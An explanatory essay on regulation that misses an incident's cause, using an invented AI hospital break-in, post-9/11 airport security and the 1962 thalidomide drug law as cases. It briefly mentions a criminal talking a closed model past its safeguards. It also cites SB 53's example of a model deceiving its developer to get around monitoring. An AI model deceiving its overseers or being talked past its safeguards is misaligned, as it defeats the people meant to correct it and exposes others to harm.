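# When regulation after an AI incident misses the incident's cause

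## What it means for a rule to miss the cause

A regulatory mismatch occurs when a government responds to a harmful event by regulating something that had little or no part in causing it. Critics have alleged such mismatches in airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and in Britain's bans on certain dog breeds. The complaint now extends to AI, because AI incidents are often technically hard to understand and legislators may act before investigators have worked out what happened.

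The standard example in AI involves two ways of releasing a model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, the numbers that encode what the model learned in training. *Responsibility follows control* explains that anyone can then download, modify and run the model on their own machines without going through the developer. The term covers only the parameters, and the definition in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, a briefing by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, leaves out the full training code and data. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders use it only through the developer's service, such as a chat website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. The developer can watch those requests, shut accounts and tighten the model's safeguards,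 the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. Publishing the weights gives up most of that control, which is why *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) argues that open-weight models need different rules from closed ones.

Suppose that a criminal opens an account with the developer of a closed model, talks the model past its safeguards and uses it to break into a hospital's network. The legislature responds by banning open-weight models. A ban a year earlier would not have changed the criminal's account, the closed model or the hospital's network. Stout (2026) raised a similar objection in a real dispute over open weights, arguing in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that a ban would miss the conduct behind the alleged harm. Supporters of a ban can reply that next year's open-weight model may be able to do what this year's closed model did. Whether that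 reply succeeds depends on what "cause" means and on what a rule is supposed to achieve.

### Several true answers to "what caused it?"

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it, but some official definitions exclude near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares definitions and finds that the public AI Incident Database accepts near misses, while the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has already happened. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, falls in between, covering some events without injury, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A regulator who counts only completed harm will have fewer causes to study.

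The causes of a road accident are easier to think about than those of a computer intrusion. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) describes a drunk 18-year-old who dies in a crash involving no other vehicle. Most people will blame the drink. A road engineer may blame a curve that is too sharp, a politician a law that lets 18-year-olds drink, and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. These answers can all be correct, and each identifies a condition that somebody could have changed and offers a different lesson for preventing another crash.

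Such answers can be proximate, contributing or root causes. The proximate cause is the last event or failure before the harm, here the driver losing control of the car. A contributing cause is a condition without which the harm would have been less likely or less severe. The drink, the curve, the drinking age and the breakup may all qualify. A root cause is a contributing cause that lets similar incidents recur if it is left in place. If sober drivers also run off the road at that curve on wet nights, the curve is a root cause, and advice about alcohol will not fix it.

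Accident investigators routinely look for deeper causes. NASA's *Human Factors Handbook* (2023) sorts the factors in a mishap into four tiers: acts, preconditions, supervision and organisation. An act may be a poor decision or a slip in a practised skill. Preconditions include the weather and the design of automated equipment. In the hospital example, the criminal's intrusion is the act, and weak safeguards and unpatched hospital software are preconditions. The manager's failure to act on the alerts is a failure of supervision, and the company's two-person abuse team is an organisational problem. An inquiry that stops at the act will identify the criminal but leave in place the conditions that made the intrusion possible.

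A chain of causes has no natural end, because every condition has conditions of its own. The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood offered a practical way to decide how far back to go. In fields such as medicine and engineering, he held, a cause is something people can produce or prevent in order to produce or prevent its effect. Popa (2016), in *Collingwood and Manipulability-based Approaches to Causation*, quotes his remark that "for a mere spectator there are no causes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006) recounts his example of a car that stops on a steep hill. A passing physicist explains that a car needs more power to climb than to travel on the level. A man from the Automobile Association holds up a loose cable and points out that the engine is running on three cylinders. Both explanations are correct, but the driver can fix only the cable.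 Collingwood added that the hill would be the right answer for a person who could flatten hills by stamping on them.

In Halpern's mathematical treatment of causation, an analyst first lists the variables that can take different values, and only those can be causes. Everything else is background, like the oxygen in a forest fire. Choosing a list is legitimate and unavoidable, but the choice limits which causes an inquiry can find. If an inquiry into the hospital break-in treats the developer's monitoring as fixed, it cannot find that poor monitoring was a cause, however much evidence it collects.

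Courts have a narrower purpose, and their findings can mislead a regulator. On 12 March 2001, two cars collided near the junction of Bago Road and the Pacific Highway in New South Wales, a known accident black spot. In *Roads and Traffic Authority v Royal*, the High Court of Australia considered whether the junction's design was a cause of the crash. Both drivers knew the junction well and nothing blocked their view, according to the law firm Cooper Grace Ward (2008), and the court found the drivers at fault, not the road authority. The court decided who was liable but left open whether a different junction would have meant fewer crashes, which is what a road planner needs to know.

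### Levers and mismatch

A lever is the product, activity, company or class of users that a rule acts on. A drug recall acts on a product, a speed limit on an activity, a banking licence on a company and a drinking age on a class of users. A rule adopted in response to an incident is a mismatch if its lever had little or no part in causing that incident. Raising the drinking age after the young driver's death would not be a mismatch, because the driver's legal access to alcohol contributed to the crash. If the car was red, a ban on red cars would be a mismatch, because the colour played no part in the crash.

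A mismatched rule acts on something other than the incident's cause, and this is easy to confuse with a rule that is too strong or too weak. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, asks where a risk attaches and whether a proposed fix acts at that point or merely gives policymakers a big hammer marked "AI". Suppose that after the hospital break-in, the legislature orders the developer to close its service to every customer for a year. The order addresses the cause, because the criminal did use that service, but it is out of proportion and therefore an overreaction. Requiring only an annual statement about abuse would also address the cause, but it would do too little and so be an underreaction. If the legislature instead required identity checks and monitoring, which are sensible measures, but hired no inspectors, the failure would be weak enforcement.

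The right fix depends on how a rule fails. A government can correct an overreaction by cutting the rule back, an underreaction by strengthening it, and weak enforcement by paying for inspectors. None of these fixes helps when the rule addresses the wrong cause. For example, more inspectors enforcing a ban on open-weight models would not have stopped the criminal from using the closed model.

### Two tests of a rule

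People who argue about whether a rule "would have worked" usually mix two questions. The first, the prevention test, is whether the rule would have prevented the incident if it had been in force and people had obeyed it about as well as they obey similar rules. The second, the risk test, is whether the rule lowers the risk that the incident revealed.

A rule can fail the prevention test even though it acts on a cause. In an example from Halpern, lightning strikes a forest while an arsonist drops a lit match, and either alone would start the fire. Both are causes on Halpern's definition, because each would make the difference if the other were absent. Yet a ban on matches would not have prevented the fire, because the lightning would still have started it. If the wood were so damp that the fire needed both, the match would still be a cause, but the ban would have prevented the fire.

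A traffic example in *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) has the same structure. Alice is texting at the wheel when Bob runs a red light, and they collide. If Alice had put the phone away, Bob would still have run the light and caused the accident. Alice is therefore cleared under the legal "but-for" test of whether the harm would have happened anyway, though most people would disagree. A ban on texting while driving fails the prevention test for this collision, but it is still a good rule because in other collisions the texting driver will be the only one at fault.

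A rule can also be one that would have prevented the incident but does little to reduce future risk. Blocking the exact wording that the criminal used against the closed model would have prevented the hospital break-in, provided the criminal tried nothing else. It would do almost nothing to stop the next criminal, who will use different words. Such rules look good in a hearing because their sponsors can truthfully say that the rule would have stopped the event in the news. Critics use the term "security theatre" for a measure that fails the risk test but makes people feel safer.

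The ban on open-weight models fails the prevention test. Its supporters have to rely on the risk test, and whether the ban passes depends on how they describe the risk that the break-in revealed. The ban does not address the risk that criminals can misuse a closed model through its developer's service. It may help if the risk is that AI models can now break into hospitals, because open-weight models tend to acquire the abilities of closed ones after a delay. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recounts how OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced comparable models in early 2025, one closed and one open-weight, before newer closed models pulled ahead and open-weight models were again catching up. *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that the lag has been about six months for several years.

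A short lag is more reason to worry about open weights, but it does not settle whether to ban them. *Open Questions On Open Weights* treats the same six months as time for warning and preparation, provided that the closed models are under control. On that view, the hospital should spend the interval patching its software. The broader description of the risk also makes honest argument harder, because almost any rule about AI will slightly lower a risk described as "AI is dangerous." The risk test is useful only if the description of the risk comes from the incident and not from the rule that somebody wants to justify.

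### Policy windows

A 1984 theory by the political scientist John Kingdon can explain why a legislature would turn to regulating open weights even after an incident with a closed model. Kingdon, who studied the federal government of the United States, described separate streams of problems, proposals and politics, in contrast to the common picture of officials noticing a problem, looking for solutions and adopting the best one. Problems come to notice through disasters, statistics and visible failures. Proposals develop among officials, academics and lobbyists, who may spend years revising an idea and getting colleagues used to it. Politics follows elections, the public mood and the pressure of organised interests.

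Now and then the streams meet and open a policy window, a short period in which a problem has enough attention for major rules to pass. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) starts from the fact that governments have the attention and resources to take up only some of the problems before them. Most windows close before anyone has used them. The people who do use them, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, already have a proposal when the window opens.

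The proposal is therefore often older than the problem its sponsors attach it to. Policy & Politics' *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2018) advises advocates to design a solution first and then look for problems to attach it to, because there is no time left to design one after the public starts to care about a problem. People were discussing restrictions on open weights well before any hospital break-in like the one imagined above. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that a major misuse incident could quickly turn public opinion and put openness at risk.

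A legislature that votes in the first weeks after an AI incident may know the proximate cause and little else, because investigations take longer. Under the EU's AI Act, companies have between two and fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. Sidhu and colleagues describe how companies using the European Commission's reporting template at first give only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave definitive root causes to the final report.

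A proposal prepared before an incident can still be a good one. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer. When scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, negotiators already had an international framework to build on, and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The protocol had been years in preparation, and it restricted the gases that did the damage. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites the "evidence dilemma" of the International AI Safety Report, in which early action can lock in rules that do not work and delay can leave people exposed. If substantial regulation of AI is coming in any case, as *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* expects, effort is better spent on deciding what the rules should target than on debating whether to have any.

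Kingdon's account is more a description than a tested law. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) notes that it is a standard reference in the study of policy but that few scholars have tried to assess it as a whole. Kingdon's account explains how a rule can miss an incident's cause without anyone being stupid or acting in bad faith, but showing that a particular rule did so requires evidence about the incident.

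### The arithmetic of a rule's benefit

A window rarely has room for every proposal, so the practical question is often which of two rules to pass. For each route by which harm can come about, let p be the probability of the harm in a given year, L the loss if it happens and r the share of that risk which the rule removes. With C for the rule's yearly cost, the yearly benefit B is

B = Σ (p × L × r) − C

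where Σ means adding up over all the routes. The product p × L is the expected harm from one route.

In an invented example, expected harm from AI is 100 units a year: 60 from failures in developers' own tests, 30 from misuse of closed models and 10 from misuse of open-weight models. An open-weight rule would remove 80% of the harm from open-weight models, or 8 units. A testing rule would remove only 30% of the harm from developers' tests, but that is 18 units, so leaving costs aside, the testing rule is worth more than twice as much. The ranking reverses if analysts have good reason to expect harm from open-weight models to rise to 50 units, because the open-weight rule would then remove 40.

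| | Harm today | Harm if open-weight misuse grows |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in developers' own tests | 60 | 60 |
| Misuse of closed models | 30 | 30 |
| Misuse of open-weight models | 10 | 50 |
| Saved by the open-weight rule (80%) | 8 | 40 |
| Saved by the testing rule (30%) | 18 | 18 |

The two rules save the same amount when expected harm from open-weight models reaches 22.5, because 80% of 22.5 is 18. A defender of the open-weight rule therefore needs to show that this harm will somewhat more than double, well short of the fivefold rise in the table. If the open-weight rule also causes 10 units a year of losses to research and commerce, it is a net loss of 2 today and a net gain of 30 in the later scenario. The share r can also be negative. If the open-weight rule drives some criminals to closed models and raises harm there by a tenth, it adds 3 units of harm, and its saving today falls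 from 8 to 5.

People do make estimates like this, though they are rough. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* considers models capable enough to raise the risk of pandemics, in a world without adequate biological defences. It puts the expected damage from releasing their weights at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, based on about 100,000 expected deaths a year and a value of $1 million to $10 million per life. To make up for that, open release would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with releasing the same models closed, and the essay expresses doubt that it would. The estimate assumes a high r, meaning that keeping the weights closed would remove most of the risk. Someone who thinks criminals will get past a closed model's safeguards anyway could accept every other figure and still find a much smaller benefit from keeping the weights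 closed.

The formula also shows why calling a rule a mismatch is different from calling it bad. In the later scenario, the open-weight rule is the better choice, even if the incident that opened the window for regulation was a failure in a developer's own test. The rule would still be a mismatch, and the 60 units of harm from such failures would remain the following year, when the window may have closed.

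### Five questions for each case

The same five questions apply to any incident and the rule that came after it, inside AI or outside it.

1. What caused the event? The answer should go past the proximate cause to the contributing causes, and to a root cause where the evidence supports one.
2. What rule followed, and on what lever does it act? The date of the first draft is worth finding, since a draft older than the event was written for some other problem.
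3. Would the rule have prevented the event, given ordinary compliance?
4. Does it lower the risk that the event revealed? The description of that risk has to come before the look at the rule.
5. What did it cost? The bill includes money, the benefits people gave up and any better-aimed rule that lost its chance in the same window.

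## Airport security after 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, 19 al-Qaeda members hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a Pennsylvania field after its passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died. Within ten weeks, the United States enacted a law that created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and put airport screening under federal control. Rules about shoes and liquids followed in 2006. Only some of these measures addressed causes of the attacks.

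### How the hijackers succeeded

The fullest account of the causes comes from the 9/11 Commission (2004), a panel of five Republicans and five Democrats. Before the attacks, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on four layers of defence against hijackers: intelligence, checks on passengers' names and profiles, airport checkpoints, and security on board. Each later layer was meant to catch what the earlier ones missed, but the Commission found serious flaws in all four.

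The intelligence failures began long before the hijackers reached an airport. In January 2000, American agencies spotted two of them in Malaysia but lost them in Bangkok. The pair flew to Los Angeles and lived in San Diego under their own names. Nobody told the FBI that one of them had a US visa, which the 9/11 Commission listed as a missed opportunity. Two of the hijackers were on TIPOFF, a State Department watchlist of some 60,000 known and suspected terrorists, but the FAA did not use it. The FAA's own no-fly list had 12 names. The long-time head of the FAA's aviation security division first heard of TIPOFF at a Commission hearing in January 2004.

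The passenger checks flagged nine of the 19 hijackers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suicide Hijacking Idea Was Ignored*, but a flag led only to a closer look at checked luggage. The FAA was worried about bombers who would check a bag and not board the plane.

The hijackers mostly carried items the rules allowed through the checkpoint. The airlines' screening guide, developed with the FAA, permitted knives with blades under four inches. In 1993, the FAA had rejected a proposal to ban all knives, because small blades were hard to detect and the extra false alarms would have lengthened the queues. Investigators thought most of the hijackers had brought permitted folding knives and had smuggled in Mace or pepper spray.

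The flight crews had been trained for a different kind of hijacking. The FAA's "Common Strategy" taught them to go along with hijackers' demands, land the plane and leave the rest to the police or the military. It was based on scores of hijackings since the 1960s, in which the hijackers had usually wanted asylum or the release of prisoners. The cockpit doors were also weak. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 4* notes that an attacker could have forced them open and that cockpit keys were widely available, though nobody knows exactly how the hijackers got in.

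The Commission considered the most important failure to be one of imagination. Officials had prepared for bombs in luggage and for hijackers who wanted to negotiate, because they had seen those attacks before. The Commission also warned that the plotters were flexible, so nobody can know whether any single change would have stopped them. The same uncertainty applies to the rules adopted later.

### A law before the inquiry

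President George W. Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act on 19 November 2001. The 9/11 Commission reported on 22 July 2004, two years and eight months later. Congress therefore legislated without the main inquiry's findings, but some of the weaknesses in the security system were already public. By 23 September 2001, the Los Angeles Times' *How Did Hijackers Get Past Airport Security?* had traced the hijackers' route through the system and identified the tolerance of small knives, a profiling system that did not account for suicide missions, and cockpits with almost no protection.

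The law addressed some of this by requiring rigid cockpit doors that stayed locked in flight, according to a bill summary on Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The Southeast Missourian's *New air security begins* reports that airlines had already taken steps to fortify the doors on some 4,000 aircraft when the law passed.

Congress spent much of its time on whether screeners should be federal employees, a partisan fight that held up the bill for weeks, according to Police Magazine's *Bush Signs Airport Security Bill*. The Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack* explains that the House had passed a version allowing contract screeners under federal supervision. Under the final law, all 28,000 screeners would move to the federal payroll within a year, and airports could apply to switch back to contract screeners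 after three years. But the small knives had got through because the rules allowed them, not because of who employed the screeners.

The intelligence failures took much longer to establish, and no airport rule could have fixed them. The 9/11 Commission's main proposals in 2004 were a national counterterrorism centre, a single intelligence director and a system for sharing information between agencies. It also complained that about 90% of the $5 billion a year spent on transport security since the attacks had gone to aviation, "to fight the last war". Ports, railways and other transport shared the rest.

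### The measures one by one

**Cockpit doors.** The FAA required hardened doors on more than 6,000 planes by 9 April 2003. The Commission concluded that a stronger door would have made little difference to the hijackings while crews were still following the Common Strategy. When pilots discussed reinforced doors in early 2001, the chairman of their union's security committee said that if a hijacker threatened a flight attendant, "I'm going to open the door". The hijackers could either break the door or make the crew open it, and removing one option would have left the other, as with the lightning and the lit match in Halpern's forest fire. Crews therefore needed new instructions as well as stronger doors.

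Passengers began fighting back against hijackers on the morning of the attacks, without any rule telling them to. People aboard the fourth plane, United Airlines Flight 93, had heard about the earlier crashes and attacked the hijackers before the plane could reach Washington. Passengers and crew have intervened several times since. They stopped Richard Reid from setting off a bomb in his shoe in December 2001, and in May 2003 they overpowered a man with wooden stakes who was trying to enter the cockpit of an Australian airliner. The 2001 hijackers had depended on passengers expecting to survive if they sat still. Future hijackers could no longer count on that, even if the government had done nothing. Anyone who credits a new rule with the absence of hijackings therefore has to account for this change in passengers' behavior first.

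Air marshals are armed officers who travel among the passengers. The United States had 33 of them before the attacks and did not assign them to domestic flights. Estimates of their later number range from 2,500 to 4,000. Outside estimates put them on fewer than 5% of flights, though a former director of the service insisted that the figure was higher. If marshals had been on a randomly chosen 5% of flights on 11 September, the chance of finding them on at least one of the four hijacked planes would have been about 19%, and the chance of finding them on all four about 1 in 160,000. Marshals address a problem that contributed to the attacks, the lack of any armed defence on board, but they are on too few flights.

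Making airport screeners federal employees had only a weak connection to the attacks. A federal screener working under the old rules would have handed back a small knife just as a private one did. A shorter list of permitted items would have helped at the checkpoint, and the FAA could have shortened it without a new agency. Screening quality did matter to some extent. Government testers had found for years that checkpoints missed even obvious test items, and the hijackers got pepper spray through although it was not allowed.

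Federal control did not solve that problem. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers for the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The tests do not show that private screeners would have done better. The testers probably knew the system's weak points, but the Commission concluded that the hijackers of 2001 had studied the system too, and all 19 got through. John Lehman, a member of the Commission, had told The Washington Times (2011) that attackers could still defeat the screening technology.

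The shoe and liquid rules were not responses to 11 September. The shoe rule dates from 2006, several years after Reid tried to bomb a flight from Paris to Miami, as Fortune (2025) notes. It correctly targeted shoes, where Reid had hidden his explosives. But it applied at American checkpoints, and Reid had boarded in Paris, so it would not have stopped him even if it had been in force.

The liquid rule followed the discovery of a plot in Britain to blow up airliners bound for the United States. *TSA's Annoying Water Bottle Policy Might Finally Come To An End* (Conard, 2026) dates it to September 2006. The rule limits each container to 3.4 ounces (100 millilitres), and all of a passenger's containers must fit in one quart-sized bag. Police had arrested the plotters before they reached an airport. Mother Jones' *Security Theater* (2009) quotes an argument that the police would have caught them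 whatever target or weapon they had chosen. That is a good reason to pay for police work, but the gap at the checkpoint was still real, because another group might have escaped the police and screeners then had no quick way to tell an explosive from a soft drink.

### Security theatre

The argument about the liquid plot comes from Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist and the best-known critic of these measures. In 2003 he coined the term "security theater" for measures that appear to do something but don't, as he explains in *Entries Tagged "security theater"*. One example is a random bag search at an underground station, because a terrorist who sees it can walk to the next station. Another is the liquid limit, because several people can carry small bottles through the checkpoint and combine the contents afterwards.

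In both examples, the attacker can see the measure and easily get around it. The same was true of a rule the TSA was rumoured to be planning after a man tried to blow up a plane over Detroit in December 2009. It would have kept passengers in their seats for the last hour of a flight. Reason's *Security Theater* quotes Schneier asking in reply why a bomber would not use the first hour.

Schneier's best-known claim is that only two things have made flying safer since 2001: stronger cockpit doors and passengers who know to resist. He has sometimes added a third item, but never the federal checkpoint. A version that Willison (2008) quotes adds air marshals as a possible third. Vanity Fair's *Does Airport Security Really Make Us Safer?* instead gives baggage matching, which stops people from checking in a bag and then not boarding.

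This is an expert's judgement and not a measurement, and other experts think even the doors are overrated. Schneier's *Consumer Reports on Aviation Security and the TSA* discusses an article in which Bogdan Dzakovic, a former FAA security agent, says that hardened doors do not work without a second door behind them. Pilots have to open the cockpit door during long flights to use the toilet or collect a meal, and for those few seconds it does not block an attacker.

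### What a saved life costs

In *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008), the engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller tried to quantify the comparison. They considered only exact repeats of 11 September, in which hijackers seize a plane and crash it into a target. They assumed that without new security such an attack would happen once every ten years and kill 3,000 people, or 300 a year on average.

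Stewart and Mueller next decided how much of that risk each measure removes. They attributed half of the reduction to measures taken before boarding, such as intelligence, watchlists and checkpoints. They divided the other half equally among cockpit doors, resistance by passengers and crew, and air marshals, so each got 16.67%. Marshals can help only if they are on the plane, so Stewart and Mueller multiplied the marshals' share by 10%. This was their assumed chance that a flight has marshals aboard, about twice the usual estimate. A measure's cost per life saved is its yearly cost divided by the number of lives it saves in a year.

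| | Hardened doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Share of the risk removed | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Lives saved a year, out of 300 | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |
| Range when other assumptions vary | $400,000 to $2 million | $90 million to $450 million |

American regulators typically accept a cost of between $1 million and $10 million per life saved. Reinforced cockpit doors easily meet that standard, but air marshals cost far more per life saved.

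The equal shares are a guess, and Stewart and Mueller say that passengers probably deserve more, but the result does not depend much on that guess. The doors cost under $10 million per life saved as long as they remove at least 1.33% of the risk. The marshals would cost $30 million per life saved even if no other security measure worked. Stewart and Mueller cite Schneier as one of the experts who rate the doors highly, so their study and Schneier's list are not fully independent evidence. The case against the marshals does not depend on expert ratings, because it follows from their high cost and the small share of flights they cover.

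A later paper avoids guessing how often terrorists will attack. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, ask how often attacks would have to happen for a measure to pay for itself. They use the benefit formula from the previous section for a single route to harm. A measure breaks even when p × L × r = C, which gives

p = C ÷ (L × r)

For the air marshals, C is $1.2 billion a year, the sum of the service's budget and the value of the seats airlines give up. L is $50 billion, a middle figure between the loss from an attack like the one on the Pentagon ($10 billion) and the loss from one like the destruction of a World Trade Center tower ($100 billion).

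The share r is small because the other layers come first. Stewart and Mueller estimate that all the other security measures, leaving out armed pilots and secondary barriers, would already foil 93% of hijackings. Marshals who are on one flight in ten can stop only a tenth of the remaining 7%, which is a little under 1% of the total. Rounding up to 1% gives

p = $1.2 billion ÷ ($50 billion × 0.01) = 2.4

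The marshals are therefore worth their cost only if, without them, terrorists would succeed in more than two such attacks every year. The unrounded figure is nearly four. A light secondary barrier that protects the cockpit while the door is open would cost $13.5 million a year across the American fleet, about a ninetieth of what the marshals cost. It would pay for itself if terrorists attempted one such attack every 200 years. It also deals with the weakness that Dzakovic pointed out.

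Stewart and Mueller assumed that each layer of security before boarding, including the checkpoint, catches 10% of terrorists. They called this conservative and cited other researchers' estimates of 50% to 85% for checkpoint screening. In the 2015 tests, screeners caught the undercover testers about 4% of the time. Lowering the rate for one of the eleven layers from 10% to 4% hardly changes the paper's result for the marshals, but the tests show that expert estimates of screening can be far from its actual performance.

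### Deaths on the road

Driving is far more dangerous per mile than flying, so people who switch from planes to cars increase their risk of dying. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, compared road deaths before and after the attacks, controlling for time trends, weather and road conditions. They estimated that travellers' response to the attacks caused 327 extra driving deaths a month in late 2001, which is more than the number of people who died aboard the four planes. The effect weakened over time, but the total may have reached 2,300. Another abstract of the study gives 344 deaths a month and about 2,170 in total.

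These deaths resulted from the attacks, but only some resulted from the security rules. Many people drove in late 2001 because they were afraid to fly, and would have done so even if the queues had been short. In *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, Schneier (2013) cites a separate estimate for the rules themselves, which attributes 500 or more extra road deaths a year to short-haul passengers who drove to avoid the new delays and charges at airports.

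The estimate of 500 deaths a year comes from a single study and may not hold for later years. In Stewart and Mueller's main scenario, terrorists would kill 300 people a year if there were no new security. If the estimate of 500 is even roughly right, the delays killed more people in a year than perfect security could have saved. The hardened cockpit doors caused almost none of these deaths, because they don't make passengers queue.

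### What defenders of the measures say

Defenders point out that deterrence is hard to observe. Air marshals had made 59 arrests by the time of the 2008 study, none of them related to terrorism. There may have been no terrorists to arrest, or the marshals may have frightened them away. The hijackers of 2001 chose their weapons to suit the checkpoint rules, so terrorists do pay attention to what screeners look for, but they may respond by switching to a different method or target. A lack of attacks is also poor evidence that a measure works. Before 2001, no one had hijacked a plane within the United States for a decade, and the FAA took this as a sign that the problem was under control.

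Another reply is that reassurance has value in itself. In *Remarks on Signing the Aviation and Transportation Security Act*, Bush (2001) said the new law should give Americans "greater confidence when they fly". Schneier accepts part of this, writing in an essay excerpted in *Bruce Schneier about aviation security* (2009) that security is "both a feeling and a reality". The road deaths make the argument stronger than critics usually admit. If fear of flying was killing hundreds of people a month in late 2001, a measure that only calmed passengers could have saved many lives. The National Guard soldiers who patrolled airports that autumn may have had this effect. But the argument could justify a visible measure for a few months and hardly for 20 years, because the fear fades while the queues remain and continue to lead people to drive instead.

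The best defence of checkpoint screening is that it protects against other threats. Stewart and Mueller's calculations cover only hijackers who want to crash a plane into a target, and a cockpit door does not stop a bomb in the cabin. Former members of the 9/11 Commission wrote in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Reflections on the 10th Anniversary of the 9/11 Commission Report* that Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen had advanced bomb-making skills and had already attempted several attacks on American aviation. The Commission itself had asked for better checkpoint screening in 2004. So it would be wrong to dismiss screening just because it would not have stopped the hijackers of 2001. But its defenders have to show that it finds bombs, and the 2015 tests are the most direct and most damaging evidence on that question.

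### Twenty years of shoes and liquids

The shoe rule lasted 19 years. Kristi Noem, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, ended it in July 2025 and credited new technology and the government's layers of screening, according to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025). The department's press release, TSA's *DHS to End 'Shoes-Off' Travel Policy* (2025), also promised shorter waits and more hospitality. Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025) reports that passengers who paid about $78 every five years for PreCheck, the TSA's faster lane for travellers it has vetted, had kept their shoes on since 2013. For those 12 years, millions of other passengers took off their shoes for a check that the TSA waived for people it considered low-risk.

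The liquid rule is still in force. In September 2026, the TSA was considering letting some PreCheck passengers carry full bottles of water, but CBS News' *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles* (2026) reported that the 3.4-ounce limit remained for other liquids. The exception would apply only at airports with new 3D scanners that can recognise water. ABC7's *TSA considering allowing some travelers to bring water bottles through security* (2026) reported that the rollout of the new PreCheck lanes would take about a year. London's Heathrow Airport, which has similar scanners, already allows containers of up to two litres.

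Mueller and Stewart, writing for the Cato Institute, suggest that such rules last because officials fear the public's reaction if they relax a measure, even one that fails a cost-benefit test. An official who drops the liquid limit will take the blame if someone later brings down a plane with a liquid bomb, but nobody will blame officials for the time passengers lose in the queue if the limit stays.

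## The 1962 US drug law after thalidomide

Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in the late 1950s and early 1960s. The United States responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, best known for requiring companies to prove that a new drug works before they sell it. That rule did not address the cause of the disaster, because thalidomide worked as a sedative, and proving this would not have revealed that it harmed the fetus. But the rule did address a serious problem that existed before thalidomide, so it is a good test of whether rules that miss an incident's cause are always a waste.

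### How thalidomide reached Americans

The German company Chemie Grünenthal released thalidomide in the late 1950s. Doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness because it relieved nausea. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, companies sold the drug in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until the authorities banned it in November 1961. Many of the babies it harmed had hands growing directly from the shoulders and feet directly from the hips. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) puts the number of babies harmed in Germany at more than 2,500.

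The American licensee, Richardson-Merrell, applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in September 1960. Under a 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence that its drug was safe, and the application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA rejected it. The application was assigned to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined the agency. According to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, the company kept pressing her and sending what it considered proof of safety, but she kept refusing because the evidence was poor. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to the birth defects. The Cato Institute (2024) points out that the FDA did not discover this link and argues that its reviewers had no reason to suspect it from the data they had.

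Kelsey's refusal kept thalidomide off the market, but patients still received it. The 1938 law exempted drugs that doctors were investigating, and in practice nobody supervised the investigations. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that the company distributed more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 physicians, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, at least 624 of them pregnant. Doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. In *Thalidomide*, an August 1962 letter to constituents, the Arizona congressman Morris Udall confirmed that the distribution had been legal.

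Seidman counts ten deformed babies whose mothers had taken tablets from American sources in the first three months of pregnancy. The FDA identified 17 American cases in all, presumably including women who got the drug abroad. The exemption for trials had therefore failed to protect patients, while the existing safety rule had worked only because one reviewer was stubborn.

### Kefauver's bill

Senator Estes Kefauver, a Democrat from Tennessee, began investigating the drug industry in 1959 with hearings on prices and patents, according to FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. His draft bill would have denied patents to modified drugs unless they worked significantly better than the originals. It would also have let any company sell a patented drug after three years in return for royalties, according to MDedge. Requiring proof of efficacy was part of the same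 campaign, because patients who bought ineffective drugs were wasting their money.

Morton Mintz, then a reporter at The Washington Post, recalls in Nieman Reports that Kefauver's opponents gutted his bill at a meeting they kept secret from him. A few weeks later, on 15 July 1962, the Post published Mintz's story about Kelsey and thalidomide, which followed a tip from one of Kefauver's aides. The amendments became law on 10 October. Kefauver's side had thus helped create the political opportunity to pass its bill.

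Not everything in the bill got through. The price provisions failed, while the efficacy rule survived and Congress added some new provisions.

### What the law changed

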